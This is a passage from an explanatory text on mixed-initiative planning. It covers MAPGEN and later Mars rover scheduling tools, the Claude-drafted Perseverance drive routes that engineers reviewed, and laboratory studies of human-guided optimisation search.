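Edits of this kind were hard to support. A planner normally builds a plan by making a series of choices and undoing some when it gets stuck, and a user's edits disrupt that process. EUROPA also could not propagate constraints through a plan that contained a contradiction. MAPGEN therefore needed an additional procedure that adjusted the plan after a user's change to remove any inconsistencies.

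### The hopper and the three planning commands

Requests that were not in the plan waited in a holding area called the hopper. Since the scientists had asked for more than the rover could do, the hopper would rarely empty. The TAP could move an activity from the plan back to the hopper, for example to make room for something more important.

She could ask the planner to schedule activities from the hopper with any of three commands, which left different amounts of the work to the program:

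| Command | What the TAP decided | What the program decided |
|---|---|---|
| Plan all | Nothing further | Which requests to include, when to do them and what supporting activities they needed |
| Plan selected goals | Which requests to add next | Where they fitted in the existing plan, and their supporting activities |
| Place selected goals | One activity to add, and roughly when | The time nearest to her choice that it could find, and any supporting activities |

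The first command was the closest to traditional push-button planning, and operators rarely used it. The second let the TAP build the plan in stages. She might begin with the drive, check the result, add the panorama the scientists wanted from the new position, then see what else would fit. The third treated the time she chose as a guide instead of a requirement. If she asked for a spectrometer reading at noon and the arm was busy until 12:20, the program could schedule the reading for 12:20 instead of refusing the request.

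All three had to return control to the user quickly, and finding the best possible set of activities could take far too long. The developers therefore limited how much effort the planner could spend trying to fit in each activity, with the limit depending on the activity's priority. When the planner exceeded the limit, it dropped that activity and moved on.

Suppose a low-priority image clashes with several planned activities. The planner might try it before the drive, then after it, then swap two other activities to make space. A classical planner would continue until it found a place for the image or proved there was none. MAPGEN's planner would stop once it had used up the image's search allowance, leaving more time for a high-priority request that was also hard to place.

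The planner was therefore incomplete, like the one in TRIPS, and could leave out an activity that would have fitted. Bresina and colleagues say that "plan all" still produced plans with a near-optimal number of science observations, though they give no figures. Counting observations is a narrow measure, because a plan with more of them can still leave out the most important one.

Dropping activities also avoided a problem with classical planners, which return no plan at all if they can't achieve every goal they receive. Because the list of requests was deliberately too long, that would have happened almost every sol.

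### Who could do what, and when

MAPGEN enforced constraints constantly, but it planned only on request and asked the user no questions. Ari Jónsson, one of MAPGEN's developers, pointed out in an article in SpaceNews that having the software enforce the rules also made enforcement uniform across the two rovers.

This division fits Horvitz's rule for when a program should act, though the developers did not present it that way. Breaking a flight rule could damage the rover, and the program did not have to guess whether the TAP wanted to avoid that, so it could act without asking. Choosing the next activity to schedule depended on her priorities, many of which the model did not contain, so the program waited for a command.

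The lack of questions is more surprising, since TRAINS-95 had asked the manager for a route when it could not find one. When MAPGEN's planner could not fit an activity in, it left that activity out, and the TAP could then try a different time, remove something else or give up on the request. This avoided interrupting someone working against the clock, but it left her to discover what had gone wrong, and the program was poor at explaining why it had failed.

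The program also had more influence over the plan than this division suggests. Its ordering choices constrained ordinary moves just as flight rules did. When an activity stopped moving, the TAP could not tell from the movement alone whether the cause was a safety rule, a scientist's condition, or an arbitrary choice the program had made an hour earlier. If she didn't think to try a super-move, she might accept the program's ordering without realising she could change it.

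### What the TAP could not tell it

The Constraint Editor accepted only hard constraints. Scientists could require that three sky images be at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart, but could not ask for them to be spread out as much as possible. They could limit a spectrometer reading to between 10:00 and 15:00, but could not state a preference for noon.

The TAP could partly get around this. She could place the reading at noon by hand, and the reference schedule would keep it near there. To spread out the images, she could raise the minimum gap from 30 minutes to 40, check whether the plan still worked, and then try 50. Bresina and colleagues considered this too slow and too crude. Some preferences also concerned the whole plan, such as ending the sol with the battery well above its minimum charge. Before the landings, Ai-Chang and colleagues had planned to make the program turn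 the camera mast less, because they expected the mechanism to wear out.

After the landings, the developers extended the Constraint Editor to accept preferences about when activities start and end and how far apart they are. They then had to decide how to combine conflicting preferences. Suppose one schedule satisfies the first of two preferences 90% and the second 40%, while another satisfies both 60%. The first schedule has the higher total, 130 against 120, but the second is better if schedules are judged by their least satisfied preference. Under a third rule, neither is better, because each satisfies one preference more fully than the other schedule does. Bresina and colleagues had methods for finding the best schedule efficiently under four rules of this kind, if the preferences met certain mathematical conditions. No rule is correct for every sol, so someone on the mission would still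 have had to choose a rule.

Optimising preferences also takes time, and the TAP would have to wait. *Mission Operations Planning with Preferences* (Bresina, Khatib and McGann, 2006) therefore studied methods that do not search exhaustively, to keep the extra computation within reasonable limits.

Users wanted other kinds of control too. Sometimes they wanted to break a rule temporarily, for instance to see how a plan would look with an extra activity before deciding what to remove. MAPGEN always kept its plan consistent, so it didn't allow this. The developers designed a way to switch individual rules off and on again, but never had the chance to implement it. Users also wanted to protect a period of time or a set of activities from automatic changes. A participant in the TRAINS-96 trial had made a similar request, to lock a route.

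Other requests were for help deciding what to leave out. Bresina and colleagues thought the system should be able to work out what the TAP would have to remove, in order of priority, to let the rover drive further, or which parts of a panorama would fit if the whole did not. MAPGEN could help her try each option, but she had to think of the options herself. The team therefore began adapting Karen Myers's work on giving advice to planners, including a way to show users several plans that differed in important respects.

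## What operators did with planning tools on Mars missions

MAPGEN could plan a whole sol for Spirit or Opportunity with one command, but operators rarely used that command and instead built the plan a few requests at a time. On later Mars missions, developers also had to find out how much of the day's plan operators would hand over to software.

### A plan the TAP could not explain

The "plan all" command scheduled nearly as many observations as possible. However, Bresina and colleagues report that its plans tended to lack an intuitive structure, so the TAP had trouble explaining them to the people who had to approve them at the meeting. For example, a scientist might ask why the planner had put a picture of the sky between two arm measurements of the same rock. The true answer might be only that the picture fitted there when the planner scheduled it, which would not help the TAP defend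 the plan.

The plans also did worse on qualities that the model left out. For example, engineers had to turn the approved plan into sequences of commands, which is much more complicated for some plans than for others. A planner that maximizes the number of observations doesn't account for this.

Adding requests in small groups dealt with much of this without a more capable planner. According to Bresina and colleagues, using the "plan selected goals" command repeatedly gave a result similar to planning everything at once. Operators still found it more intuitive, partly because they could understand and adjust the plan at each stage. They also had a complete plan ready at almost any moment, which matters when the rover needs its instructions by a fixed time. If the finished plans were similar, the operators gained mainly from watching the plan take shape. The developers don't report how often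 operators used each command, but they had little reason to exaggerate when they wrote that users avoided the most automated feature they had built.

Operators valued two simpler features at least as much as automatic planning: the ability to remove an activity from the plan, and the constant enforcement of constraints. Together, these let the TAP try out changes without fixing constraint violations by hand after each one. For example, the TAP could remove a panorama, see whether a longer drive then fitted, and restore the panorama if it did not.

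### Twenty to forty percent more science

The mission's investigators and managers estimated that MAPGEN increased the mission's science return by 20% to 40% compared with the manual planning used on Mars Pathfinder, which landed in 1997. Their estimate was subjective and had no control.

Pathfinder is a poor baseline for measuring MAPGEN's effect. Its small rover, Sojourner, stayed close to its lander, while Spirit and Opportunity could drive away from their landing sites and carried more instruments. The later mission also had a different team and different procedures. Any of these differences could change how much science a sol produced, and a retrospective comparison could not separate their effects from MAPGEN's.

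A fair test would have given two teams the same requests for the same sol and had one plan with MAPGEN and the other with APGEN alone. The testers would also have had to decide what to count, because 20% more observations might add much less than 20% more science if the extra ones were low-priority pictures of the sky. The investigators were well qualified to judge the value of the data, but they had never run these rovers without MAPGEN and had to imagine what they would have achieved that way.

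Some gain is plausible, because a TAP who can get a valid plan quickly can try more combinations before the deadline and leave less of the sol empty. The estimate also shows that people who depended on the tool thought it was worth having. But it isn't precise enough to distinguish a gain of 20% from one of 5%, and its range is not a measured interval.

### Explanations too long to read

Bresina and colleagues wrote that the clearest lesson from operations was that the software needed to give better explanations, especially when it could not do what the user asked. MAPGEN could explain a conflict by displaying a nogood, a minimal set of constraints that cannot all hold together. Removing any one of them would resolve that conflict. The TAPs found this useful when editing constraints, where a conflict might be as simple as three images that have to be 30 minutes apart in a period of 50 minutes.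 During plan building, when a nogood could contain hundreds of constraints, only the developers used the display, for debugging.

The nogoods grew so long because of how people and the planner took turns. When the TAP asked for another activity, MAPGEN began to enforce that activity's constraints on a plan it had built without them. The new constraints often clashed with orderings the planner had chosen earlier to keep other activities apart. Many of those orderings concerned small steps inside larger activities, such as warming a camera. A large activity's duration depended on its steps, so if the duration mattered to the conflict, the nogood included all the constraints among the steps. A chain of eight activities with 25 such constraints each would produce a nogood of 200 constraints, plus the links between the activities.

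Bresina and colleagues proposed to compress nogoods in stages:

1. Replace the steps inside an activity with a single statement of its length. The 25 constraints become "the panorama takes 50 minutes".
2. Merge runs of activity lengths and scientists' constraints into one item, since the TAP should already know about them. The planner's own ordering choices, which she has never seen, then stand out.
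3. Where the chain wanders through a large part of the plan between two of the planner's choices, replace the whole stretch with one statement about where the planner put the activities at each end.

On examples from the mission, the first two stages typically shortened a nogood by a factor of ten. A nogood of 300 items would still have 30, too many for someone under time pressure, which is presumably why the developers wanted the third stage. They also recognised that a summary could be confusing, so they suggested letting the user expand any part of it.

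When a plan contained several conflicts, the Constraint Editor displayed the first one it found, waited for the user to fix it, and then displayed the next. The developers considered showing the conflict that was easiest to understand, or finding a constraint shared by several conflicts, so that dropping it would resolve them all. Either approach would require listing the conflicts, whose number can grow exponentially with the size of the plan.

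The work covered only the easiest case, in which one conflict rules out the new activity wherever it is placed in the plan. If the activity fails at each of twenty possible times because of a different conflict, the explanation has to combine all twenty. Bresina and colleagues report that the nogoods became ten times shorter, but they describe no trial in which TAPs read the shorter versions.

Operators never got the other controls they had wanted, which would have let them state preferences, break a rule temporarily and freeze part of a plan. Some of these needed research. Others stalled because the mission restricted software changes while the rovers were operating, which is sensible when a bug could waste a sol or destroy a rover.

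### Back to planning by hand

The next two Mars surface missions did not simply adopt MAPGEN. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) traces the tools from one mission to the next. Phoenix, a stationary lander that arrived in 2008, had a planning interface called PSI and used a procedural scheduler in APGEN, so ground software could still place activities. In their interviews, Hazelrig and colleagues found no mention of autonomous scheduling on board the lander.

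Operators of the Curiosity rover, which landed in 2012, used an interface called MSLICE. Its developers added a component called Plan Advisor in response to feedback from the Spirit and Opportunity missions, and users could enter constraints between activities. But people went back to doing the scheduling themselves. Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, write that on earlier rover missions other than Spirit and Opportunity, science planners built the schedule by hand and made sure it met every constraint. Curiosity's operators still use the constraint features only occasionally, mainly to convey their intent.

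NASA was also reluctant to put a scheduler on a rover. In 2007, engineers proposed two additions to Spirit and Opportunity: AEGIS, which lets a rover choose targets for its instruments, and an onboard scheduler called CASPER. The mission approved AEGIS and rejected CASPER. Curiosity's designers evaluated an onboard scheduler and left it out, though the rover later received AEGIS. Hazelrig and colleagues do not give the reasons. One difference is that a bad schedule can affect everything the rover does that sol, rather than wasting an observation as a bad choice of target does.

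When planners on Earth schedule activities at fixed times, they have to guess how long each one will take and leave a margin in case it runs over. Curiosity's activities finished on average 28% sooner than predicted. At that rate, an activity planned for an hour takes about 43 minutes, and a rover that must wait for the next fixed start time sits idle for the other 17. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) reports that every Mars rover mission so far has had difficulty predicting how much time and energy activities will need. A better planner on the ground cannot recover the idle time, because nobody knows it is available until the activity ends.

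### Perseverance's scheduler and its explanations

Managers decided in 2018 that planning for Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, should take five hours. Curiosity and the earlier pair of rovers had each needed two teams working across 16 hours when they landed, and the Perseverance mission did not have the staff for that. *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) introduced a scheduler called Copilot to produce plans more quickly. Users entered activities and constraints in a separate tool, COCPIT. JPL developed COCPIT with an Ames team that, according to NASA, had worked on planning tools for four other Mars missions.

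Copilot is simpler than MAPGEN's planner. It schedules activities in order of priority and never moves them afterwards. If an important activity takes the only slot that a less important one could use, the less important one is left unscheduled, even when shifting the first by ten minutes would make room for both. MAPGEN's planner could revise such choices.

The developers accepted this weakness because they wanted to put the same scheduler on the rover, where it would have only a share of a slow processor and run several thousand times slower than on a typical laptop. Even without revising, a run took an estimated 60 seconds. They used the same method on the ground so that the team would learn how the rover would behave.

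At first Copilot did a narrow job. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) reports that, from landing, Copilot added to the plan the periods when the computer woke up and shut down and when the heaters ran. These periods are tedious to work out by hand. Perseverance's battery charges only while the computer is asleep, each sleep must last a minimum time, and an instrument needs longer heating when the air is colder, so moving one observation can change several periods. Scientists also have little reason to care when a heater comes on, as long as their instrument is warm. Operators had valued MAPGEN for similar chores.

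Much of the safety checking stayed manual. By landing, the team had automated about 60 of roughly 800 flight rules, because the basic software for running a rover had taken up its time. Separate engineering teams checked the rest.

Agrawal and colleagues built Crosscheck to explain why Copilot had failed to schedule an activity. They noted that MAPGEN did not explicitly indicate the reason. Crosscheck first finds the point in the scheduling order at which the activity stops fitting. Suppose an arm measurement is fortieth in priority and was left out of the schedule. Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with only the most important half of the other activities. If the measurement now fits, Crosscheck tries again with more of them, and if not, with fewer. After about six runs, it has found the earliest point at which the measurement fails. Changing anything the scheduler places after that point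 cannot help.

Crosscheck then works out which constraints conflict at that point. Suppose the measurement faces three:

- It must take place between 10:00 and 12:00.
- It must follow a drive, which ends at 11:00.
- It needs the arm, which is busy from 11:30 to 13:00.

Any two of these constraints can be met together. Without the arm's other work, for example, the measurement could start at 11:00. But all three leave only 11:00 to 11:30, which is too short. Crosscheck tests the constraints one at a time, then in pairs, then in threes, until it finds the smallest set that leaves no time for the measurement. The planner can then ask the scientists to accept a time after 13:00, or look for a way to end the drive ten minutes earlier.

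Many activities contribute to an energy shortage, so it needs a different explanation. Crosscheck lists everything that has used energy up to a chosen time, starting with the largest consumer. The planner might find that heating the wheels for a drive used far more energy than any observation, and try moving the drive.

In realistic plans, no conflicting set had more than three members, while MAPGEN's nogoods had hundreds. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because Crosscheck merges all constraints of one type before testing them, and there are only seven types. Copilot's simpler scheduler probably helps as well. It has already fixed the times of earlier activities, so an explanation can refer to them as facts, while MAPGEN's time ranges depended on each other in long chains. A weaker planner can be easier to explain, but the user then has to find some of the solutions a stronger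 one would have found.

Before the rover landed, the developers held weekly sessions in which science planners used Copilot and Crosscheck together. They report that users could usually see what to change just by reading the notes attached to a failed activity. Some terms were unfamiliar to people without a scheduling background, and the developers expected new users to need more training. They give no success rates or times.

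### Letting the rover change the schedule

Perseverance's onboard planner uses the time and energy left over when activities finish early. Gaines, Chien and colleagues designed it to adjust the day's activities when they fail, take more or less time than expected, or leave the battery in an unexpected state (*Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*, 2022). The mission had once hoped to start using the planner 90 days after landing, but it started on 5 October 2023, more than two and a half years after landing.

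The team handed over decisions in stages:

| Date | Software decided | People decided |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | When the computer was awake and when heaters ran | Fixed times and order for the activities themselves |
| August 2023 | Times on the ground schedule, within the limits people set | When each activity was allowed to run and which others it had to follow |
| October 2023 | On the rover, whether to start activities earlier or later | The order of the activities, as well as their limits |
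| By May 2024 | On the rover, also the order of activities and whether to include optional ones | Limits, dependencies and which activities were optional |

*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes the October 2023 stage, in which activities could move closer together when earlier ones ended early but could not change order. The planner could already do more, but the ground software added constraints to every plan to preserve the order and limit how far activities could shift. Connell and colleagues thought the extra work was worthwhile because it built trust and let engineers test the system in parts. They concluded that earning trust was often harder than developing the software.

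Before the change, the onboard planner controlled the rover for about half an hour with dummy activities, then through periods of sleep and communication, and finally for a whole sol of real work. More than 150 staff attended training, and for about six months a specialist joined the planning and analysis teams to help people who were used to fixed times. The team assured scientists that they would still control what their activities did and when the rover was allowed to do them.

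Operators had to learn that the planner did not search for the best schedule. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that an experienced person might expect the rover to group activities to save heating, and be surprised by how "dumb" it was. In nine cases out of ten, it would start an activity as early as the limits allowed, even if that wasted energy. They taught users to expect this and argued for a tool that would find energy-saving times on the ground, within the limits users had set. A planner that people can predict may be more useful than one that makes better schedules but keeps surprising them. This is consistent with what happened to MAPGEN's "plan all".

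People also had to learn a new way to state what they wanted. Instead of scheduling a picture for noon, they had to decide how early and how late it could be taken. At first, the software allowed a group of activities to run only at times when every activity in it was permitted. The teams found this too restrictive and accepted a looser rule that would work nearly all the time. Some of their limits were evidently preferences that the tool, like MAPGEN, had forced them to express as constraints.

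The onboard planner could accept a preferred time for each activity, a feature MAPGEN's users had wanted. The mission left this and several other features switched off because they were not useful enough to justify the work of testing them and building them into operations. The mission did allow optional activities, which the rover carries out only if it has the time and energy. These were popular for studying the atmosphere. One scientist wrote that "'optional' is our friend" after the rover filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them.

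Some planning decisions stayed manual or fixed because of the hardware. The heater switch on the sample-handling arm disturbs the arm's force readings, so operators have to make the rover stay awake through several activities in a row, which its planner would not otherwise do. Another instrument has to stay within such a narrow temperature range that there is little flexibility in how it is heated.

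By 29 January 2025, the system had carried out 257 plans covering 429 sols, and no fault had forced the team to return to the old method. Of the mission's 159 anomaly reports over the same period, 25 involved the new system in any way, and six of those concerned activities that failed. Planning shifts averaged 6.5 hours, well over the goal of five and not much less than the seven that Curiosity's single team needed in 2020. The system also saved energy that planners often could not use, because the ground software's cautious forecasts did not show how much would be available. When the battery was nearly full, the rover stayed awake to avoid overcharging it.

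Waldram concludes that the system made the rover significantly more efficient, and the abstract of a 2026 talk, *Trusted AI on Mars*, claims that the onboard planner improved both the quantity and the quality of what the mission returned. These claims, like most of what is known about MAPGEN, come from people who built or introduced the tools. Builders know best when a feature went into use, what it did and why they left something out. Their admissions of problems, such as a planning shift that runs an hour and a half over its target, are especially useful because they have reason to play such problems down. They are less reliable on benefits, because they choose which successes to describe and may leave out operators who disliked the system.

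Perseverance offers a better comparison than Pathfinder did, because the same rover worked for more than two years without the onboard planner. Waldram gives totals for the period after the planner came into use, including 13 kilometres driven and four rock cores collected, but no matching figures for the period before. A comparison would also have to allow for changes in the terrain, the scientific goals and the rover's declining power supply. It is easier to believe that the planner saves time than to trust any figure for how much, because a rover that can start the next activity early wastes less of the time left over from the last one.

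The hardest part to automate may be deciding what the plan is for. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021), a study of Mars operations teams, found that the intentions behind a plan form gradually, through many exchanges between scientists and engineers. Some coordinating roles emerged only months after operations began. A scheduler that needs a complete list of activities and limits can be used only after those exchanges have produced one.

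### Two drives planned with a language model

In December 2025, JPL tried generative AI on planning drives, which means choosing a path across the ground. This is a different problem from scheduling a sol, which means dividing time, energy and equipment among many activities according to rules that engineers have written down. The day's schedule may show the whole drive as one activity with a duration and an energy requirement. The person planning the route has to look at pictures and judge whether a patch of sand might trap the wheels, which is hard to express as a formal constraint.

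Rover drivers usually plan a route by placing waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions, no more than about 100 metres apart. Perseverance can steer around obstacles between them by itself. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how one of Anthropic's Claude models, a vision-language model that works with both images and text, produced the waypoints instead. It analysed images taken from orbit and terrain slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path with waypoints.

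Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the language that rover drivers use.

The engineers ran the commands through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. An annotated NASA image shows the planned route for the second drive beside the route the rover took.

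According to Anthropic, engineers reviewed the model's plans and made minor changes, so JPL's statement that the model created the route without the input of human route planners is true at most of the first draft. In one narrow corridor, pictures taken from the ground, which the model had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more finely than the model had. JPL's account does not mention any edits and says that the model used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on. Anthropic's version of this detail is probably right, because the company had no obvious reason to invent corrections to its own model's work.

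The model's route served as a draft, which people with more information then corrected. Neither account gives the number of changes, how long the review took, or what the drivers would have planned by themselves. The successful drives show that the final routes were safe enough, but the rover's own steering and the engineers' corrections contributed to that. Two demonstrations also can't show how the method would do on harder ground, such as the sand that permanently trapped Spirit in 2009, where a mistake could be much more serious.

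The engineers estimate that the method will halve the time needed to plan a route. The actual saving will depend on how quickly drivers can check a path they didn't draw. Besides checking that a simulated rover stays upright, a driver may want to know why the path goes left around a boulder, especially if she is thinking of moving the path. TAPs had the same need when they had to defend a plan that MAPGEN had built by itself.

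## Controlled experiments on sharing the work with a planner or optimiser

The Mars missions offered no clean comparison between planning with the software and planning without it. In the 2000s, a few groups ran laboratory experiments in which they gave the same problem to a program working alone and to a program with a person's help. The problems were small, and there were often only a handful of participants.

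### Steering a search

Researchers at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories in Massachusetts worked on optimisers, programs that look for the solution with the best score. One of their test problems, Delivery, was like the bakery's Friday round, but larger. The aim was to deliver as many packages as possible to 300 customers with a truck that could drive only a limited distance. In another, Crossing, the aim was to rearrange the points of a diagram so that fewer of the lines between them crossed.

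Their programs used local search, which starts with a complete solution and makes small changes to it, such as adding one customer to the route. A simple local search accepts only improvements, so it gets stuck when every small change makes the solution worse. Tabu search makes the best change available, even one that makes the solution worse, and temporarily forbids undoing it.

The user could alter the solution by hand, return to an earlier one, and start or stop the search. She could also restrict the search by giving each customer a high, medium or low "mobility". The program could choose only high-mobility customers to move, and it could not make any change that affected a low-mobility customer. If she correctly judged that half the routes were already as good as possible, freezing them would shrink the search by far more than half, because the number of combinations grows so quickly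 with the size of the problem.

A person can help by seeing changes that the program would not reach in small steps. Suppose five Delivery customers live in a village 20 km off the route. Removing one of them saves almost nothing, since the truck still has to visit the other four, so the program tends to keep all five. A person looking at the map can remove them together, set them to low mobility so that the program can't put them back, and let it use the 40 km saved to reach customers elsewhere. *Human-Guided Tabu Search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2002) describes this as a good strategy for Delivery.

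The researchers trained seven students for two to four hours each and ran 80 ten-minute trials, half with tabu search and half with a simpler, exhaustive search. They then let tabu search run alone on the same problems for two and a half hours. The table compares ten minutes of guided tabu search with increasingly long runs of tabu search alone, over 20 trials for each problem.

| Time the program ran alone | Delivery: guided result better / worse | Crossing: guided result better / worse / tied |
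|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16 / 4 | 14 / 3 / 3 |
| 60 minutes | 8 / 12 | 10 / 8 / 2 |
| 150 minutes | 4 / 16 | 9 / 9 / 2 |

On average, the program working alone needed 61 minutes to match ten minutes of human-guided search on Delivery, and 79 minutes on Crossing. People were also more effective when they guided tabu search than when they guided exhaustive search. Tabu search alone matched the results of guided exhaustive search in less than half an hour.

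This is good evidence that a trained person can add something to an optimiser, but how much depends on the optimiser. The researchers ran unoptimised code on a 1,000 MHz computer and used a general-purpose tabu search. On the Crossing problems, a set of standard graph-drawing programs averaged 36.6 crossings, slightly fewer than the 37.9 that tabu search averaged alone in five minutes. A faster computer would shorten the hour that the program needed alone, but it would also speed up the guided search. In *Human-guided search*, a survey of the project, Klau, Lesh and colleagues (2009) list the effect of faster algorithms on the value of human guidance as an open question.

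In a second experiment, the program ran for five hours, and then an experienced user spent half an hour improving the result. Klau and colleagues report that the users improved the solutions more than ten extra hours of unguided search did. Their averages support this for Delivery and for a factory scheduling problem. On Crossing, the program alone did slightly better, averaging 250.75 crossings against 251.13, apparently because it found a much better solution in one of the eight cases. The researchers were among the users, so the experiment shows what people who know the algorithm very well can do.

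The team had tried guided search on truck routing in 2000. Klau and colleagues summarise that work, by Anderson, Lesh, Marks and others. Schedules produced by 90 minutes of computation followed by 90 minutes of guidance needed 11.88 trucks on average, compared with 12.06 for the program alone after 20 hours. This saved about one truck in every five or six problems. The best known solutions averaged 11.5.

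On a problem of packing rectangles into a strip, the researchers asked users to get 1% closer to the optimum than the program had in two hours. The users took about 15 minutes on average and always succeeded within 30, but they knew the score they had to beat, and the program did not get the same extra time. Users found it difficult to guide the search on a simplified protein-folding problem, perhaps because the geometry is hard to picture, although one of the researchers improved a solution from a five-hour run in under an hour. The program alone found what were then record solutions to some of these problems, so difficulty in guiding the search does not mean that the program will do badly.

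### Which parts people did well

A good result for guided search does not show what the person contributed, so Scott, Lesh and Klau (2001), in *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization*, tested three parts of the job separately. The task was to route trucks to 100 customers, each of whom could take deliveries only at certain times. The three participants were software professionals and computer science graduate students who had used the system for at least eight hours.

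**Focusing the search.** Three participants each set the mobilities for ten schedules, and the program then searched each schedule for up to two minutes. The researchers compared the results with an unrestricted search of the same schedules. All three participants' searches were ahead for the first 30 to 40 seconds, but only one still was after two minutes. The participants had picked out regions worth searching briefly, and the unrestricted search had time to catch up. Scott and colleagues suggest that a system could encourage short searches or gradually relax the user's restrictions.

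**Finding the customers to move.** The participants marked the customers they thought would be part of an improvement involving two or three customers. Across the ten schedules, 109 of the 1,000 customers were part of one. One participant marked 57 customers and got 9 right, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Another marked 94 and got 18 right, compared with about 10 by chance. The third marked 284 and got 26 right, slightly fewer than expected by chance. The participants found the task very frustrating, and one remarked that choosing the best customer to move is "what the computer is good at".

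**Deciding when to stop.** The program searched without restrictions and reported its progress, and the participants chose when to halt it. They stopped after just under a minute on average and still got 74% to 81% of the improvement that the full two minutes would have produced. A fixed limit of 60 seconds would have achieved 68%, and a fixed limit of 90 seconds would have achieved 80%.

Scott and colleagues conclude that people are especially good at managing the computer's effort and at focusing short searches, and less good at spotting promising places by eye. The result for stopping is the clearest, but the comparison was weak because participants could see the progress reports, which a fixed time limit ignores. The researchers did not test a rule such as "stop after 20 seconds without an improvement", which would use the same information. They acknowledge that computers might one day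 automate whatever strategy people use to focus the search.

They also trained two novices for two hours and gave them about 40 focusing trials each, with clearer feedback. The novices' searches improved 68% of the schedules, against 56% for the unrestricted search. But they succeeded on different schedules. On a scale where 1 is the best result any search found for a schedule, their scores differed by at least 0.5 on 58% of the schedules. One novice did worse in the last few trials of each day, when he said he was tired. With only five people, these experiments can suggest how an optimiser and its user should divide the work, but they can't show how often a typical user would help.

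### Changing goals instead of searching

In the Mitsubishi experiments, users saw a solution and could steer the search for a better one. Cox and Zhang (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation*, questioned whether users should have to think of planning as search. They compared two ways of presenting planning to users of a mixed-initiative assistant.

Suppose a user has to get 100 people to a shelter by noon and has buses for only 60. If the assistant presents planning as search, she works with actions and their preconditions. She assigns a bus, finds that the goal is still unmet, goes back and tries another assignment. If it presents planning as goal manipulation, she works on the goal itself. She can move the deadline to two o'clock so that the buses can make a second trip, reduce the number of people to 60, or take buses from a less urgent goal. The program may still search for a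 plan, but she doesn't need to know that.

Cox and Zhang measured users' performance under both models and found that many did better with goal manipulation. This fits what happened outside the laboratory, where MAPGEN's users wanted help deciding which goals to drop from an overfull plan. It also fits the Mitsubishi result that people were poor at picking out individual moves.

The finding covers many users, not all, so removing the search view might make some people worse off. Comparing two whole interfaces also makes it difficult to tell whether a user might do better because she is thinking about goals or because the goals are easier to see on the screen. Both versions used an assistant, so the comparison doesn't show whether the assistant was worth having.

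### Choosing between control and automation

In *Evaluating Mixed-Initiative Systems*, Cortellessa and Cesta (2006) used methods from experimental psychology to study how users choose between sharing the work of solving a problem with a program and letting the program solve it automatically. They also studied when users turn to the program's explanations, and whether experts and non-experts differ in either respect.

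Experience could push this choice either way. Someone who knows the job well may see more faults in an automatic solution and want to fix them, while someone who knows the program well may have learned to trust it. The second idea was popular with designers. At the 2005 workshop that Ferguson and colleagues organised, Berry, Gervasio and others presented PTIME, a calendar assistant built on the hypothesis that users would let it make more decisions as it learned their preferences. Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens, reviewing the airlift scheduler at the same workshop, noted that operators had to inspect its solutions and try out alternatives before they would trust it with critical work. An experiment that compares experts with non-experts therefore has to specify whether the experts know the job, the program or both.

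Experiments on choice can show who wants control, but not who plans better with it. A user who accepts the automatic solution may trust it, or may only be in a hurry. A user who opens an explanation may be curious, confused or suspicious, and may not understand it. A laboratory also removes some of the reasons for wanting control. TAPs avoided MAPGEN's "plan all" command partly because they had to defend the plan at a meeting. A volunteer with no such meeting has less reason to reject a plan she can't explain.

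### Person, program and both

The organisers of the 2005 workshop described the field's goal as building joint systems that perform better than people or computers alone. A direct test needs three conditions: the person plans alone, the program plans alone, and they plan together. None of these experiments reported all three. Klau and colleagues compared the joint result with the program's result alone, Cox and Zhang compared two joint systems, and the TRAINS-95 trial had only the joint condition.

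The missing person-alone condition matters because without it an experiment can't show whether the software helps. The Mitsubishi researchers asked whether adding a person improved an optimiser. Mission managers and airlift commanders already had people planning by hand, so they needed to know whether adding the software would improve the plans. Probably nobody could route a truck among 300 customers by hand as well as tabu search does, so a person-alone condition might have seemed pointless there. On a plan with twenty activities, a person might do as well alone as with the program, or better if the program's first draft misleads her.

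Scoring is the main obstacle. To compare the three results objectively, researchers need a complete measure that all three are trying to improve. But a program can optimise such a measure directly, and the person's unstated knowledge can't improve the score. The Mitsubishi experiments used a complete score, so they did not test the main argument for mixed-initiative planning, which is that people know things missing from the model. The students' success is more impressive because they could contribute only their skill at searching, but the experiments offer little evidence about a scientist who dislikes a plan for reasons she never wrote down.

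Researchers also have to decide how much time each condition gets. Equal time limits ignore the fact that a program can run all night at little cost, while the user's time is expensive. Klau and colleagues sensibly reported how long the program needed on its own to match the results people reached with its help. A planner can then decide whether an hour of computing is cheaper than ten minutes of a trained person's attention, which it usually is unless the plan is urgent.

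Finding enough participants is difficult too. Stent and Allen estimated that they would need at least 100 people to measure the effect of two features of TRAINS-96. Training 100 people to use guided search, at two to four hours each, would take 200 to 400 hours before the first trial. Experts are scarcer still, and a mission cannot spare its few TAPs for weeks of experiments.

Finally, researchers were often trying to show only that sharing the work can help. Klau's team wanted to show only that "some people can guide search", so it chose students from selective universities. Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens wrote that most evaluations of the time aimed to show that mixed-initiative systems can be advantageous. They blamed slow progress on a lack of shared terms, clear measures and standard procedures, and on the number of variables in each study. They wanted researchers to ask when, how and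 by how much such systems help.

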